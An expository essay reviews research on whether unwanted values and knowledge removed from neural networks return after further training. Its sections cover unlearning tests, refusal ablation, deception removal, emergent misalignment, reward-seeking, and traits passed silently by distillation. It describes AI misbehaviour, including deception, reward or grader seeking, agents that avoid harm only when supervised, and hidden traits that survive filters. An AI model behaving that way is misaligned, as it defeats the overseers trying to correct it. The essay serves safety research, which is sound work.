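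Psychologists used relearning to look for traces of memory long before neural networks existed. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and learned them again. The second attempt took less time, and he treated the time saved as a measure of what he had retained. Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut applied a similar idea to neural networks in 1987. Their network learned a set of associations, which later learning blurred. Rehearsing only a few of the original associations restored the others too.

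Relearning speed is hard to interpret without a comparison. The edited two-weight network relearned about five times as fast as a new one, but with a language model there is often no new network to time. Deeb and Roger make this objection to earlier tests, which counted the training steps needed to restore forgotten material. Retraining on that material also teaches it again, so the model may score well afterwards even if none of it was left in the weights.

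### The retraining test for facts

Deeb and Roger's solution resembles Hinton and Plaut's experiment. They retrain the network on some of the forgotten facts and test it on the others, choosing facts so that knowing one doesn't help in guessing another. If the facts left out of retraining also come back, they must have been in the weights all along.

One set of facts contained major events of the 20th century and their years. The researchers split it at random into five parts of 157 facts each and applied an unlearning method to all five. Then they retrained the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. They did the same with exam questions grouped into unrelated subjects, and with questions about hazardous knowledge, with overlapping items removed. The main model was Llama 3 with 8 billion weights.

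They made the model unlearn the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested it with multiple-choice questions, so the result did not depend on one wording. They also tried six learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, and kept the best result from up to six passes through the data. They tried this many settings because, if any reasonable amount of retraining restores the facts left out of that retraining, the unlearning method has only hidden them.

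The result is a recovery rate:

accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Gentle unlearning does not explain this, because retraining still restored much of what the model had supposedly forgotten when the researchers applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on material the model was meant to keep fell to 25%.

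The rate doesn't correct for guessing, but this matters little when recovery is high. Suppose the original model scores 75% on four-option questions and the retrained model scores 66%. The rate is 66/75, or 88%. If we first subtract the 25% expected by guessing from both scores, the rate is 41/50, or 82%.

Guessing matters much more in Deeb and Roger's experiment with invented birthdays. They fine-tuned a model on random birth years for made-up people, then tried to remove that knowledge. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. A control model that had never seen the birth years scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining. If the original model knew nearly all the birth years, a recovery rate of around 31% would mean no recovery, and the two successful methods may have removed almost all of that knowledge.

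Facts added by fine-tuning were easier to unlearn than facts from pretraining, at least in this one data set. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. This calls for caution in research on values, because experimenters usually create emergent misalignment with a short fine-tuning run. A method that completely removes misalignment created this way might still fail on a value that formed over months of training.

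The researchers also checked whether the test could find information they knew was there. They taught a model another set of birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. Then they froze those layers and did the unlearning in the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first. To make the hiding as selective as possible, they trained the model to keep answering questions about other people's birthdays. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly raised accuracy to 83% on those left out of the retraining set.

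A low recovery rate still does not prove removal. An unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so recovering the facts in four parts of the data would not help recover those in the fifth. Recovery may also be low because some methods aim to make retraining slow or difficult.

### Adapting the test to a value

The same procedure could work for the keys agent, with one important addition. The figures here are all invented. The agent goes after spare keys in 80% of test mazes before the edit and in 5% after it. Its developers sort key-rich mazes into five kinds that differ in size, layout and wall colour. They retrain the edited agent on recordings of hoarding in four kinds and test it in the fifth, where it hoards in 70% of mazes.

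By itself, the 70% could mean that the old value has come back or that the recordings have taught a new one. The developers therefore give the same retraining to a control agent that never had the value, such as one that trained with plenty of key-rich mazes from the start. The control hoards in 15% of the test mazes. The recovered share of the value is

(70 − 15) / (80 − 15) = 55/65, or about 85%.

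The numerator is how much more hoarding retraining produced in the edited agent than in the control. The denominator is the largest difference that retraining could have produced if the edit had removed nothing. A result of 0% would mean that the edited agent was no readier to hoard than an agent with no history of hoarding.

The control is essential because its score changes the result even when the other scores stay the same. If the control had hoarded in 60% of mazes, the recovered share would be 10/20, or 50%. If it had hoarded in 70%, the share would be zero, and the recordings could account for everything the edited agent did. Deeb and Roger's rate doesn't include a control, so it would be about 88% in both of these cases and in the original example.

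The calculation assumes that retraining would leave the original agent at 80%. Developers should check this by retraining the original too, as Deeb and Roger do. If the original rose to 90%, the recovered share would drop to 55/75, or 73%. They should also apply the edit to a copy of the control before retraining it, because an edit can change how quickly a network learns anything. Finally, they need many mazes. With 100 mazes used to measure each percentage, the 95% confidence interval around the 85% recovered share runs from roughly 67% to 102%, even without counting differences between training runs.

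Keeping the retraining examples independent of the test examples is a bigger obstacle. Unrelated facts are easy to separate, since learning when the World Health Organization was founded does not help anyone date the first Moon landing. But a value carries over to new situations by definition, so examples of hoarding in blue-walled mazes may well teach an agent to hoard in grey-walled ones. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that abilities such as coding are also hard to divide into independent parts. Emergent misalignment is an extreme case, because retraining on narrow bad examples would soon make the control misbehave broadly as well, leaving little difference for the test to measure.

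Retraining on smaller sets of recordings can help. Developers could retrain both agents on 5 recordings, then 20, then 100, and so on, and plot how often each agent hoards in untrained mazes. If the edited agent reaches 50% after 20 recordings and the control only after 400, the old value has reduced the number of recordings it needs by 95%. This is Ebbinghaus's measure again, with the control agent's training used in place of the first round of learning. Examples of a value can teach it to either agent, so the comparison measures only how much less training the edited agent needs.

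### Forgotten material that harmless data restores

Later training can bring back a removed value even when nobody intends it to. *Benign relearning* is the return of forgotten material after fine-tuning on harmless data that does not contain it. Researchers had mostly attributed this to subject matter shared by the new data and the forgotten material. In one well-known case, a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after training on general descriptions of the characters.

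Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that recovery depends more on the form of the retraining text than on its subject. They reexamined an earlier benchmark that had found stronger recovery from data closer to the forgotten topic. Its data sets differed in size, and because each model trained for one full pass, larger sets produced more weight updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues gave every data set the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery, most of the advantage of on-topic data disappeared. For Harry Potter trivia, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" text worked about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

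They then compared subject and form directly, using 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights learned all the answers, then unlearned those about ten authors. The target questions gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. One set of harmless data contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. Another contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded like the target questions.

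To measure similarity of form, the researchers counted d, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into another, and calculated

1 − d / (length of the longer text).

For example, "key" and "keys" differ by one character out of four, so they score 0.75. The name questions about other authors scored 0.45 on average against the target questions, and the other questions about the same authors scored 0.23.

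Under all three unlearning methods, training on similarly worded questions restored the forgotten names more consistently than training on other examples about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on examples about the same ten authors restored none of the names, even though the examples contained them. Training on the names of other authors restored the forgotten names after a few updates. In the unlearned model, the similarly worded questions produced activations and gradients much closer to those of the target questions, so training on them moved the weights in much the same direction as training on the target questions would have.

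A plausible explanation is that unlearning had partly taught the model not to answer questions of that form, and practice at answering them reversed this. The experiment tested facts the model had learned through fine-tuning, and no comparable study covers values. If the result carries over to values, the riskiest later training for the keys agent would be in mazes that look like the corrective ones but call for different behaviour. For example, a maze with ten keys and five chests that each take two keys would be harmless in itself, because the agent should collect everything, but it would reward the moves that the correction had made less likely.

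### The pull of earlier training

A broader explanation is that networks drift back towards whatever they learned from the most data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They derive it by treating a language model as a program for compressing text. If the model gives a text probability p, that text can be stored in −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts a data set well also compresses it well.

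Their theorem concerns three data sets. D₁ is large and stands for pretraining, D₂ is much smaller and stands for alignment training, and D₃ is a still smaller set used for later fine-tuning. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, and let l be the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be scores that rise as the model gets worse at compressing D₁ and D₂. As the later data grow, both scores rise, and

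dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl),

where Θ means that the two sides match up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, a little further training degrades the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the data sets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the soft spring much further than the stiff one.

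The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Within each data set, the frequencies of different texts must follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call this their main theoretical limitation. The three data sets must also differ greatly in size and be independent of one another. Most importantly for removal, the theorem describes a model trained on all three sets pooled, so it doesn't account for the order of training. Developers train on the sets one after another, and Brown and Young's maze experiments showed that order can affect the final preferences.

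The researchers also fine-tuned three Llama models in stages and saved a copy after each stage. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Training a later copy back toward an earlier one gave a lower training loss than training forward in all 27 comparisons, although the gap was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case).

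In another experiment, researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more of the positive reviews or safe answers initially scored higher for positivity or safety, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The initial fall in scores was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

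This second experiment is weaker evidence of a pull towards pretraining than it seems, because the later data directly taught the opposite behaviour. A model trained on many positive examples gives negative ones a very low probability, so each negative example produces a larger correction. That alone could explain why those models fell faster, but not why they ended below the others.

Later training on harmless data is a better test. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each of 15,000 ordinary instructions would change the weights of a safety-trained model. They fine-tuned copies of the model on 3,000 examples chosen in different ways, then measured how often attacks got harmful answers from each copy. For a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training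 on the examples with the strongest effect on the weights, to 12.7% with random examples, and to only 5.8% with those that had a moderate effect. Many of the examples with the strongest effect called for very short answers, which clashed with the model's wordy style.

Training on these examples also left the model's predictions closer to those of the pretrained model (a KL divergence of 0.14, against 0.18 for the middling examples) and further from those of the safety-trained one (0.25 against 0.17). The drift was therefore towards the pretrained model, as elasticity predicts. Bach and colleagues also checked whether the gradients pointed back towards the pretrained weights, but found only modest correlations, from 0.18 to 0.41. These appeared in the final layer but not the middle ones, and the part of the final layer that showed them varied between models.

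If elasticity holds, a value that a model absorbed from a huge pretraining corpus would tend to outlast training on a small corrective data set, while one added by a short fine-tuning run might fade with little intervention. This fits Deeb and Roger's finding that invented birthdays were easier to remove than historical dates. The keys agent had no pretraining on text, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. By analogy, however, the effects of 200 million steps of seeking keys would tend to outlast those of a brief correction.

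### A behaviour that returns while the edit stays

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) found that a removed value can return without later training undoing the edit, so developers can't rely on comparing weights to detect its return. They cut the refusal direction out of the weights of five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, completely in three and partially in the other two. Developers want to keep refusal, but removing it is a convenient way to study how a removed disposition returns. On average, the share of harmful requests that the models refused fell from 90% to 6%.

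The researchers then fine-tuned the models on a general set of instructions and answers, in which about one in 1,000 answers was a refusal. The refusal rate rose back to 61%. On average across the five models, the edit lost 69% of its effect, ranging from 44% in Llama 3 8B to all of it in SOLAR. In unedited models given the same training, the refusal rate rose only from 90% to 94%, so the training did not raise refusal by a similar amount in every model.

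To see whether the edit itself had gone, let E be the change that the edit made to the weights and U the change made by fine-tuning. The fraction of the edit that fine-tuning reversed is

−⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²,

where ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies the matching entries of U and E and adds up the results. If fine-tuning had restored the original weights exactly, U would equal −E and the fraction would be 1. Across 20 runs, which included a second kind of edit and a second kind of training, it averaged 0.09% and never exceeded 0.79%.

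Fine-tuning changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the refusal direction as along random directions. But the new pattern of weights along the refusal direction had little in common with the old one, with an average cosine of 0.071. Refusal must therefore have come back largely through another mechanism. Glass and colleagues did not identify this mechanism, and they leave open whether fine-tuning created it or reused something the edit had not touched.

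Developers who only check that an edit is still in the weights could therefore miss the behaviour's return. Removing the same direction again might not help if the behaviour no longer depends on it. Glass and colleagues expect this but did not test it.

The experiment also mixes the two routes of return. The fine-tuning data contained refusals, which taught the behaviour directly. But refusals rose from 6% to 61% when only one example in 1,000 was a refusal, which suggests that plenty of useful machinery remained. Glass and colleagues had no control model that had never learned to refuse. Training one on the same data would have shown how much the examples could teach by themselves. They did make a second edit, which shortened the models' answers, and few of the training examples directly opposed it. That edit kept 73% of its effect on average, which fits the idea that return depends on what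 the later training favours. However, the results varied widely between models, and in SOLAR the effect vanished.

### Removing deception ten times

Developers might hope that a value which comes back after one removal will eventually run out of places to hide. Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tested this with deception in DistilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million weights. Deception here meant giving a false statement when the prompt asked for one. Kapelko used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Each feature received the score

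(highest activation on deceptive statements) / (average activation on true statements + ε),

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Kapelko disabled up to 50 of the top-scoring features, fine-tuned the model for five passes on deceptive statements alone, and then began the cycle again.

The overall deception score dropped sharply after each removal but returned to its starting level or higher within a few passes of training. Ten cycles produced no lasting decline, while the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose 36%, from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that deception is spread through the network and entangled with general language ability.

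The data do not support so strong a conclusion. The model is tiny by present standards, and it was trained on deceptive text after every removal, so the return of deception may show only that it could learn what it was taught. Most of the rise in perplexity also happened during this retraining, not at removal. Ten rounds of training on a narrow set of statements could degrade a small model even with no features disabled. Kapelko suggests disabling random features as a control for future work. Repeating the retraining with no features disabled would be just as useful, because it would show how much of the damage came from the deceptive text.

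The score also compares a maximum with an average, so one strong response to a single deceptive statement can make a feature look important. And it measures activity inside the network, not how often the model states a falsehood. The experiment still shows that a low score just after an edit can be very short-lived.

### When the environment still rewards the value

Even after an edit removes a value completely, further training can teach it again, and the reward need not depend on that value. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simple simulation in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A separate trait that had no effect on the reward became more common when it tended to accompany high quality and less common when it accompanied low quality.

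The paper analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form,

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / average of w.

Here z is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it does not, and w is how strongly training reinforces that attempt. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when attempts that show the trait are reinforced more strongly, on average, than those that do not. If no attempt shows the trait, z is always 0, so the covariance is 0 and nothing changes.

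This is why the small rate that often remains after an edit matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the edited keys agent rushes to the nearest key in 5% of its attempts, and that each round of training reinforces those attempts 1.5 times as strongly as the rest. The odds of the behaviour then grow by half in every round, and after eight rounds it occurs in most attempts. Cutting the initial rate to 0.05% would only delay this until round 19, and preventing it would require a rate of exactly zero.

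In practice, a removed value may not return if the model very rarely shows the behaviour tied to it, because training uses a limited number of attempts and may never include that behaviour. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes small models that had to learn to switch to a hammer after their default tool failed to open a chest. When the switch appeared in one in 23 decisions in their initial training text, the models learned it in nine out of ten runs that used small groups of attempts. When the switch was much rarer, reward training strengthened the default habit and left the models worse off than before.

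However, a behaviour can return in a situation where it has not yet succeeded. In one run, the model never tried the hammer under a particular rule during reward training, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Success elsewhere had strengthened a general skill of switching after a failure. A value also works across situations, so if hoarding is rewarded in a few large mazes, it could come back in small ones where the agent has not hoarded since the edit.

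Glass and colleagues also found that after reward training on conversations, the edited models still refused only 7% of harmful requests, although the grader gave harmful answers low scores. Here too, part of the reason may be that the models seldom refused and few prompts called for refusal, so the training had little refusal to reinforce. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, and Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the difference in results to the method.

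### Why varied training favours general strategies

The variety of training environments affects which values return when a network is trained with reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

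Training across more environments can reinforce a strategy that works everywhere more than tricks specific to each environment. If 10,000 rewarded attempts are spread evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be reinforced 1,000 times. With 1,000 environments, that falls to 10 times, while a strategy that works everywhere can still be reinforced all 10,000 times. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a similar reason to expect models to pursue a single goal across all contexts.

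In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward seeking can start with a very low probability and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is nearly straight on log-log axes, so each tenfold cut in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor. An edit that makes a general value very rare, but not absent, amounts to lowering its starting probability, so under this model, varied enough training would eventually undo the edit. Valuing a grader's approval should be much harder to keep out than valuing keys, because approval is useful wherever there is a grader, while keys are useful only in mazes with chests.

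Evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that reward training made o3 side more with its grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reward training, but did not find the effect. Researchers have not yet shown which features of the training explain the difference.

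### Separating the two routes

Developers can find out which route a value took by giving the edited network and a control two kinds of further training. For the keys agent, one kind would use mazes with no keys, where hoarding cannot earn reward, and the other would use the original mazes, where key-seeking is rewarded. After each kind of training, they would test both agents in mazes with ten keys and three chests.

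If the edited agent hoards again after training without keys and the control does not, the edit left traces. If both agents start to hoard in the original mazes after about the same number of steps, those mazes teach the value to any agent, and the developers need to change the mazes or the reward. If both hoard in those mazes but the edited agent starts much sooner, the edit left traces and the mazes also teach the value. The developers then need to fix both problems, because a cleaner edit alone would only slow the return of hoarding in the original mazes, and better mazes alone would leave traces that later, unrelated training might reactivate.

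## Making a removal last

Developers can try to keep leftover traces from reviving a removed value by preventing the traces while the value is forming, clearing them from the finished network, or training a new network that never had them. Preventing them requires more knowledge in advance, and training a new network takes the most computation.

### Confining what the network learns

Traces are hard to find partly because ordinary training lets every example change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, instead chose in advance which part of a network could learn from which examples. Training passes gradients backwards from the loss through the network's connections, and their method multiplies them by chosen numbers on the way. If part v of the network feeds several parts u, the gradient at v becomes

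g(v) = Σ α(v, u) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v,

where the sum runs over every u, and researchers set α for each connection and each example. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training. Setting one to 0 stops that example's gradient from passing back through that connection. The forward calculation stays the same, so the whole network still helps to produce the output. After training, developers delete the part that learned from the unwanted examples.

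The researchers tested gradient routing on a language model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees, forests or woodland. They added extra neurons, directed the learning from the tree stories into them, deleted those neurons, and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories. To test whether the removal lasted, they retrained the model on 64 tree stories. When every tree story had been labelled, a new model trained without those stories resisted retraining best. Gradient routing did no better than RMU, another unlearning method, after the researchers accounted for the damage gradient routing did to the model's general performance.

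However, gradient routing worked better than filtering when they had labelled only some of the tree stories. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to what they call absorption. The extra neurons learn about trees from the labelled stories and then help to predict the unlabelled ones, which leaves the rest of the network with fewer errors to learn from. Gradient routing also made the model perform worse on the other stories, and the drop grew with the amount of data they routed.

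Another of their experiments comes closer to removing a value. An agent in a 5-by-5 grid could walk to a diamond, which the researchers wanted, or a ghost, which they did not. The researchers could supervise only some episodes, meaning they could check which one the agent had reached, and the agent could tell which squares were under supervision. An agent trained with ordinary rewards and penalties learned to avoid ghosts under supervision and to walk to nearby ones otherwise. For gradient routing, the researchers gave the network one module for diamonds and one for ghosts, and let each supervised episode train only the module for what the agent had reached. They then switched off the ghost module. With 5% supervision, the remaining agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much supervision. The experiment measured where the agents went, but not whether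 further training would bring ghost-seeking back.

The keys agent would be harder to divide in this way because developers could label hoarding only in the rare mazes with surplus keys. They would have to rely on absorption for the rest.

### Blocking a direction during fine-tuning

If a disposition builds on something already in the network, developers can try to keep fine-tuning from using it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model process the same answers twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one that described the speaker as careful, so the difference in activations reflected only who was supposedly speaking. For each of four fields, including code and sport, Nadaf took the subspace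 formed by the four main directions of this difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, these subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.00078 for random ones.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice. Without any intervention, 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When Nadaf removed the shared subspace from the activations at every step of the fine-tuning, the model gave no misaligned answers to any of 83 questions. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%.

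The same operation worked much less well after training. When Nadaf let the model become misaligned and removed the subspace only as it wrote its answers, misalignment fell by 36%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 52%. Nadaf gives two possible reasons for the gap, which the experiment can't distinguish. Fine-tuning may have created other routes by which the model expresses the disposition, or removing a subspace during generation may be a weaker operation than removing it throughout training. In the first case, developers would have to find the other routes too, because removing this subspace more thoroughly would not be enough. In the second, a better version of the operation might work.

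Editing the weights afterwards did no better. In one test, Nadaf removed the subspace from the weights that write to it, then measured how strongly the model had to be pushed along the subspace before misalignment appeared. The edited model needed no stronger a push than the original. This and two other failed edits relied on the same way of translating activation directions into weights, so the results do not rule out other kinds of weight edit.

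Blocking the subspace during training had a serious drawback. The model stopped giving bad advice even in the field it was trained on, where its score for following the training fell from 0.902 to zero. Losing bad medical advice is harmless in itself, but the block may also have removed the model's ability to portray a reckless character, which a novelist might need. Nadaf ran no test that could show whether it did. The score was also based on the same alignment ratings as the main result, so part of its fall followed automatically from that result.

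How developers intervene during training also matters. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which pushing a smaller model away from a similar direction, instead of removing it, raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. In another study Nadaf cites, a penalty on misaligned features worked at first, but misalignment came back during a second pass through the data.

The block protects the model only while the block is in place. The subspace was there before the fine-tuning, so later training without the block could presumably use it again. The keys agent, by contrast, started from random weights, so when training began there would have been no direction for valuing keys that its developers could block.

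### Changing what retraining restores slowly

Developers usually discover an unwanted value in a finished network. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for changes to such a network that retraining would be slow to reverse. They collected a model's activations on the material it had to forget and ranked perpendicular directions by how much the activations varied along each. The few directions with most of the variation are the dominant components, and the many with little are the minor components. For questions about dates, a dominant component might encode that the answer is a year, while minor ones help distinguish one event from another.

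For each component v, they measured how much of the change made by unlearning was lost in retraining:

recovery = ⟨h_u − h_r, v⟩ / ⟨h_u − h_o, v⟩.

Here h_o, h_u and h_r are the activations in the original, unlearned and retrained models. If the value along v fell from 10 to 2 and then rose to 9, the recovery is 7/8, or 87.5%. Ordinary unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, which often recovered by more than 90%. Minor components recovered much less.

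In one theory, retraining reverses a fraction of roughly 1 − e^(−cσ²T) of the change along a component, where σ² is the variance along that component, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. By the time retraining has reversed 95% of the change along one component, it has reversed only about 3% along another with a hundredth of the variance. The derivation treats the network as approximately linear and assumes that the retraining material has the same dominant components as the forgotten material.

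Minor-component unlearning removes the average activation and the top few components from the signal before calculating the unlearning loss, so the loss acts mainly on the remaining components. Xiao and colleagues tested it with Deeb and Roger's retraining test. The table gives results for a Llama model with 8 billion weights on hazardous cybersecurity questions, where guessing would score about 25%. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original direction, and CIR removes dominant components from the gradients.

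| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Target accuracy after unlearning | Target accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + minor components | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + minor components | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Adding the method to RMU alone barely helped here. It helped more when combined with CIR, where accuracy after retraining fell from 37.2% to 31.6%. The rise during retraining also shrank from 17.0 points to 5.7, but about half of that difference is because accuracy started higher with the method. Removing the same number of random directions gave 37.6%, so the gain seems to depend on avoiding the dominant components.

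The method may work better for removing facts than values. According to Xiao and colleagues, the dominant components carry patterns that many examples share, and the minor ones carry details of individual examples. A fact is such a detail, whereas a value is a pattern across many situations. Much of the keys agent's pull towards keys could therefore lie in the components that this method avoids changing, though nobody has tested this.

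### A strong forgetting score that does not last

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, show how far a good score after unlearning can be from a lasting removal. Their method makes a model uncertain about the material to forget, using the loss

max(0, τ·log V − H),

averaged over tokens. H is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. They set τ to 0.7. With 32,000 tokens, the target is the uncertainty of a choice among about 1,400 equally likely ones. Before each forgetting step, the method takes three steps to repair the material to keep. If that material still suffers, its weight in the loss rises quickly and falls back only slowly.

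On a benchmark about fictional authors, BLADE scored at least 0.800 on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness in a Llama model with 1 billion weights, higher than every competing method. It also remained stable through four successive rounds of unlearning on news articles, while the strongest competing method collapsed. BLADE needed less memory than the other methods but usually took 1.5 to 2 times as long.

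Toufikuzzaman and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for one pass on the forgotten facts. BLADE's combined score fell by 69% on average, and the strongest rival's by 61%. The team ran this test only once per setting and reported no control model that was never trained on the facts, so the drop does not measure how much knowledge had survived.

BLADE's design suggests that much of what it is meant to remove survives. Once the prediction for a token is uncertain enough, the forgetting loss for that token is zero and no longer drives changes to earlier parts of the network, much as in the two-weight network. BLADE also freezes all the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Switching these matrices off restores the original model, which is useful for undoing a mistake, but it also means that the edit only masks what the original weights encode.

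### Training a new network from a suppressed one

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether matching the outputs of a model that never learned an ability is enough to make its removal last. They trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the English model's predictions on both languages, until the difference was close to zero. When they retrained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A new network with random weights, trained to copy the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English model. They found the same pattern in arithmetic when the abilities to remove were multiplication and division.

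Distillation trains one network to copy another's outputs. Nothing in this training pushes the new network to rebuild machinery that never affects those outputs. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then distilled the result into a new network. Distillation slowed relearning for all three unlearning methods they tried, and in some cases relearning was nearly as slow as in a network that had never seen the material. It worked less well when the suppression had already damaged abilities that were meant to be kept.

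To save computing, they also tried damaging the suppressed network and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − α)·θ + α·β·N,

where θ stands for the suppressed weights, N is random noise and β sets its scale. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the network starts afresh. In the two-weight example, the surviving upstream weight was 2.83. With α = 0.6 and no noise, it would shrink to 1.13, and the initial speed of relearning would fall from 24 to about 3.8. Distillation would not restore it, because the output it copies is already zero.

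Larger values of α slowed relearning but made the repair take more computing. At its strongest, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% as much computing, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. A mild version, applied to hazardous knowledge in a 2-billion-weight Gemma model, slowed relearning but lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.88%. Lee and colleagues suspect the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

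For the keys agent, developers could train a new agent to copy the corrected one's moves. The new agent would lose only the tendencies that never appear in those moves. If the corrected agent still hoarded keys in grey-walled mazes and the developers included such mazes in the training, the new agent would learn to hoard there too.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Copying outputs can also pass on traits that the outputs don't appear to contain. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a teacher model that liked owls write sequences of numbers. Student models trained on the numbers named owls as their favourite animal over 60% of the time, against a baseline of about 12%, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. Misalignment could pass between models in the same way. The effect survived filters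 that removed references to the trait, according to the paper's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga*.

In the original experiments, the effect appeared only when teacher and student shared a base model. The study also gives a mathematical argument for this. If both start from the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights closer to the teacher's, even when the data is unrelated to the trait.

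Later work complicates the condition. According to DAIR.AI's summary, *Subliminal Learning*, the version published in *Nature* in 2026 adds an experiment in which traits passed between small image networks with different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that traits, including a liking for New York City, passed between different model families through normal-looking text. By contrast, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. Nature Asia notes that the mechanism remains unclear and that the traits studied, such as favourite animals, were simple.

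This matters most for the version of distillation that uses less compute, in which the student is a partly damaged copy of the teacher. Unlike a new network with random weights, the copy shares the teacher's starting point, so training it to imitate the suppressed network could pull it back towards the weights that hold the traces. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that this is not a serious problem for languages and arithmetic when the damage is heavy. However, their teachers no longer showed the unwanted ability, whereas the teacher in the owl experiment still showed a preference for owls. No experiment has established whether a masked value passes to a student in this way, which would also matter to an agent training its own successor.

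### Leaving the material out of pretraining

Filtering the training data avoids the need for a teacher model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological threats, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They searched every document for a list of technical terms. The strictest filter discarded any document containing at least two of the terms, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder filter used a small language model to review some of the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

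The filtered models performed as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer usually defeat safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid a safeguard that scrambles activations. The filtered models' main weakness was that they could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it.

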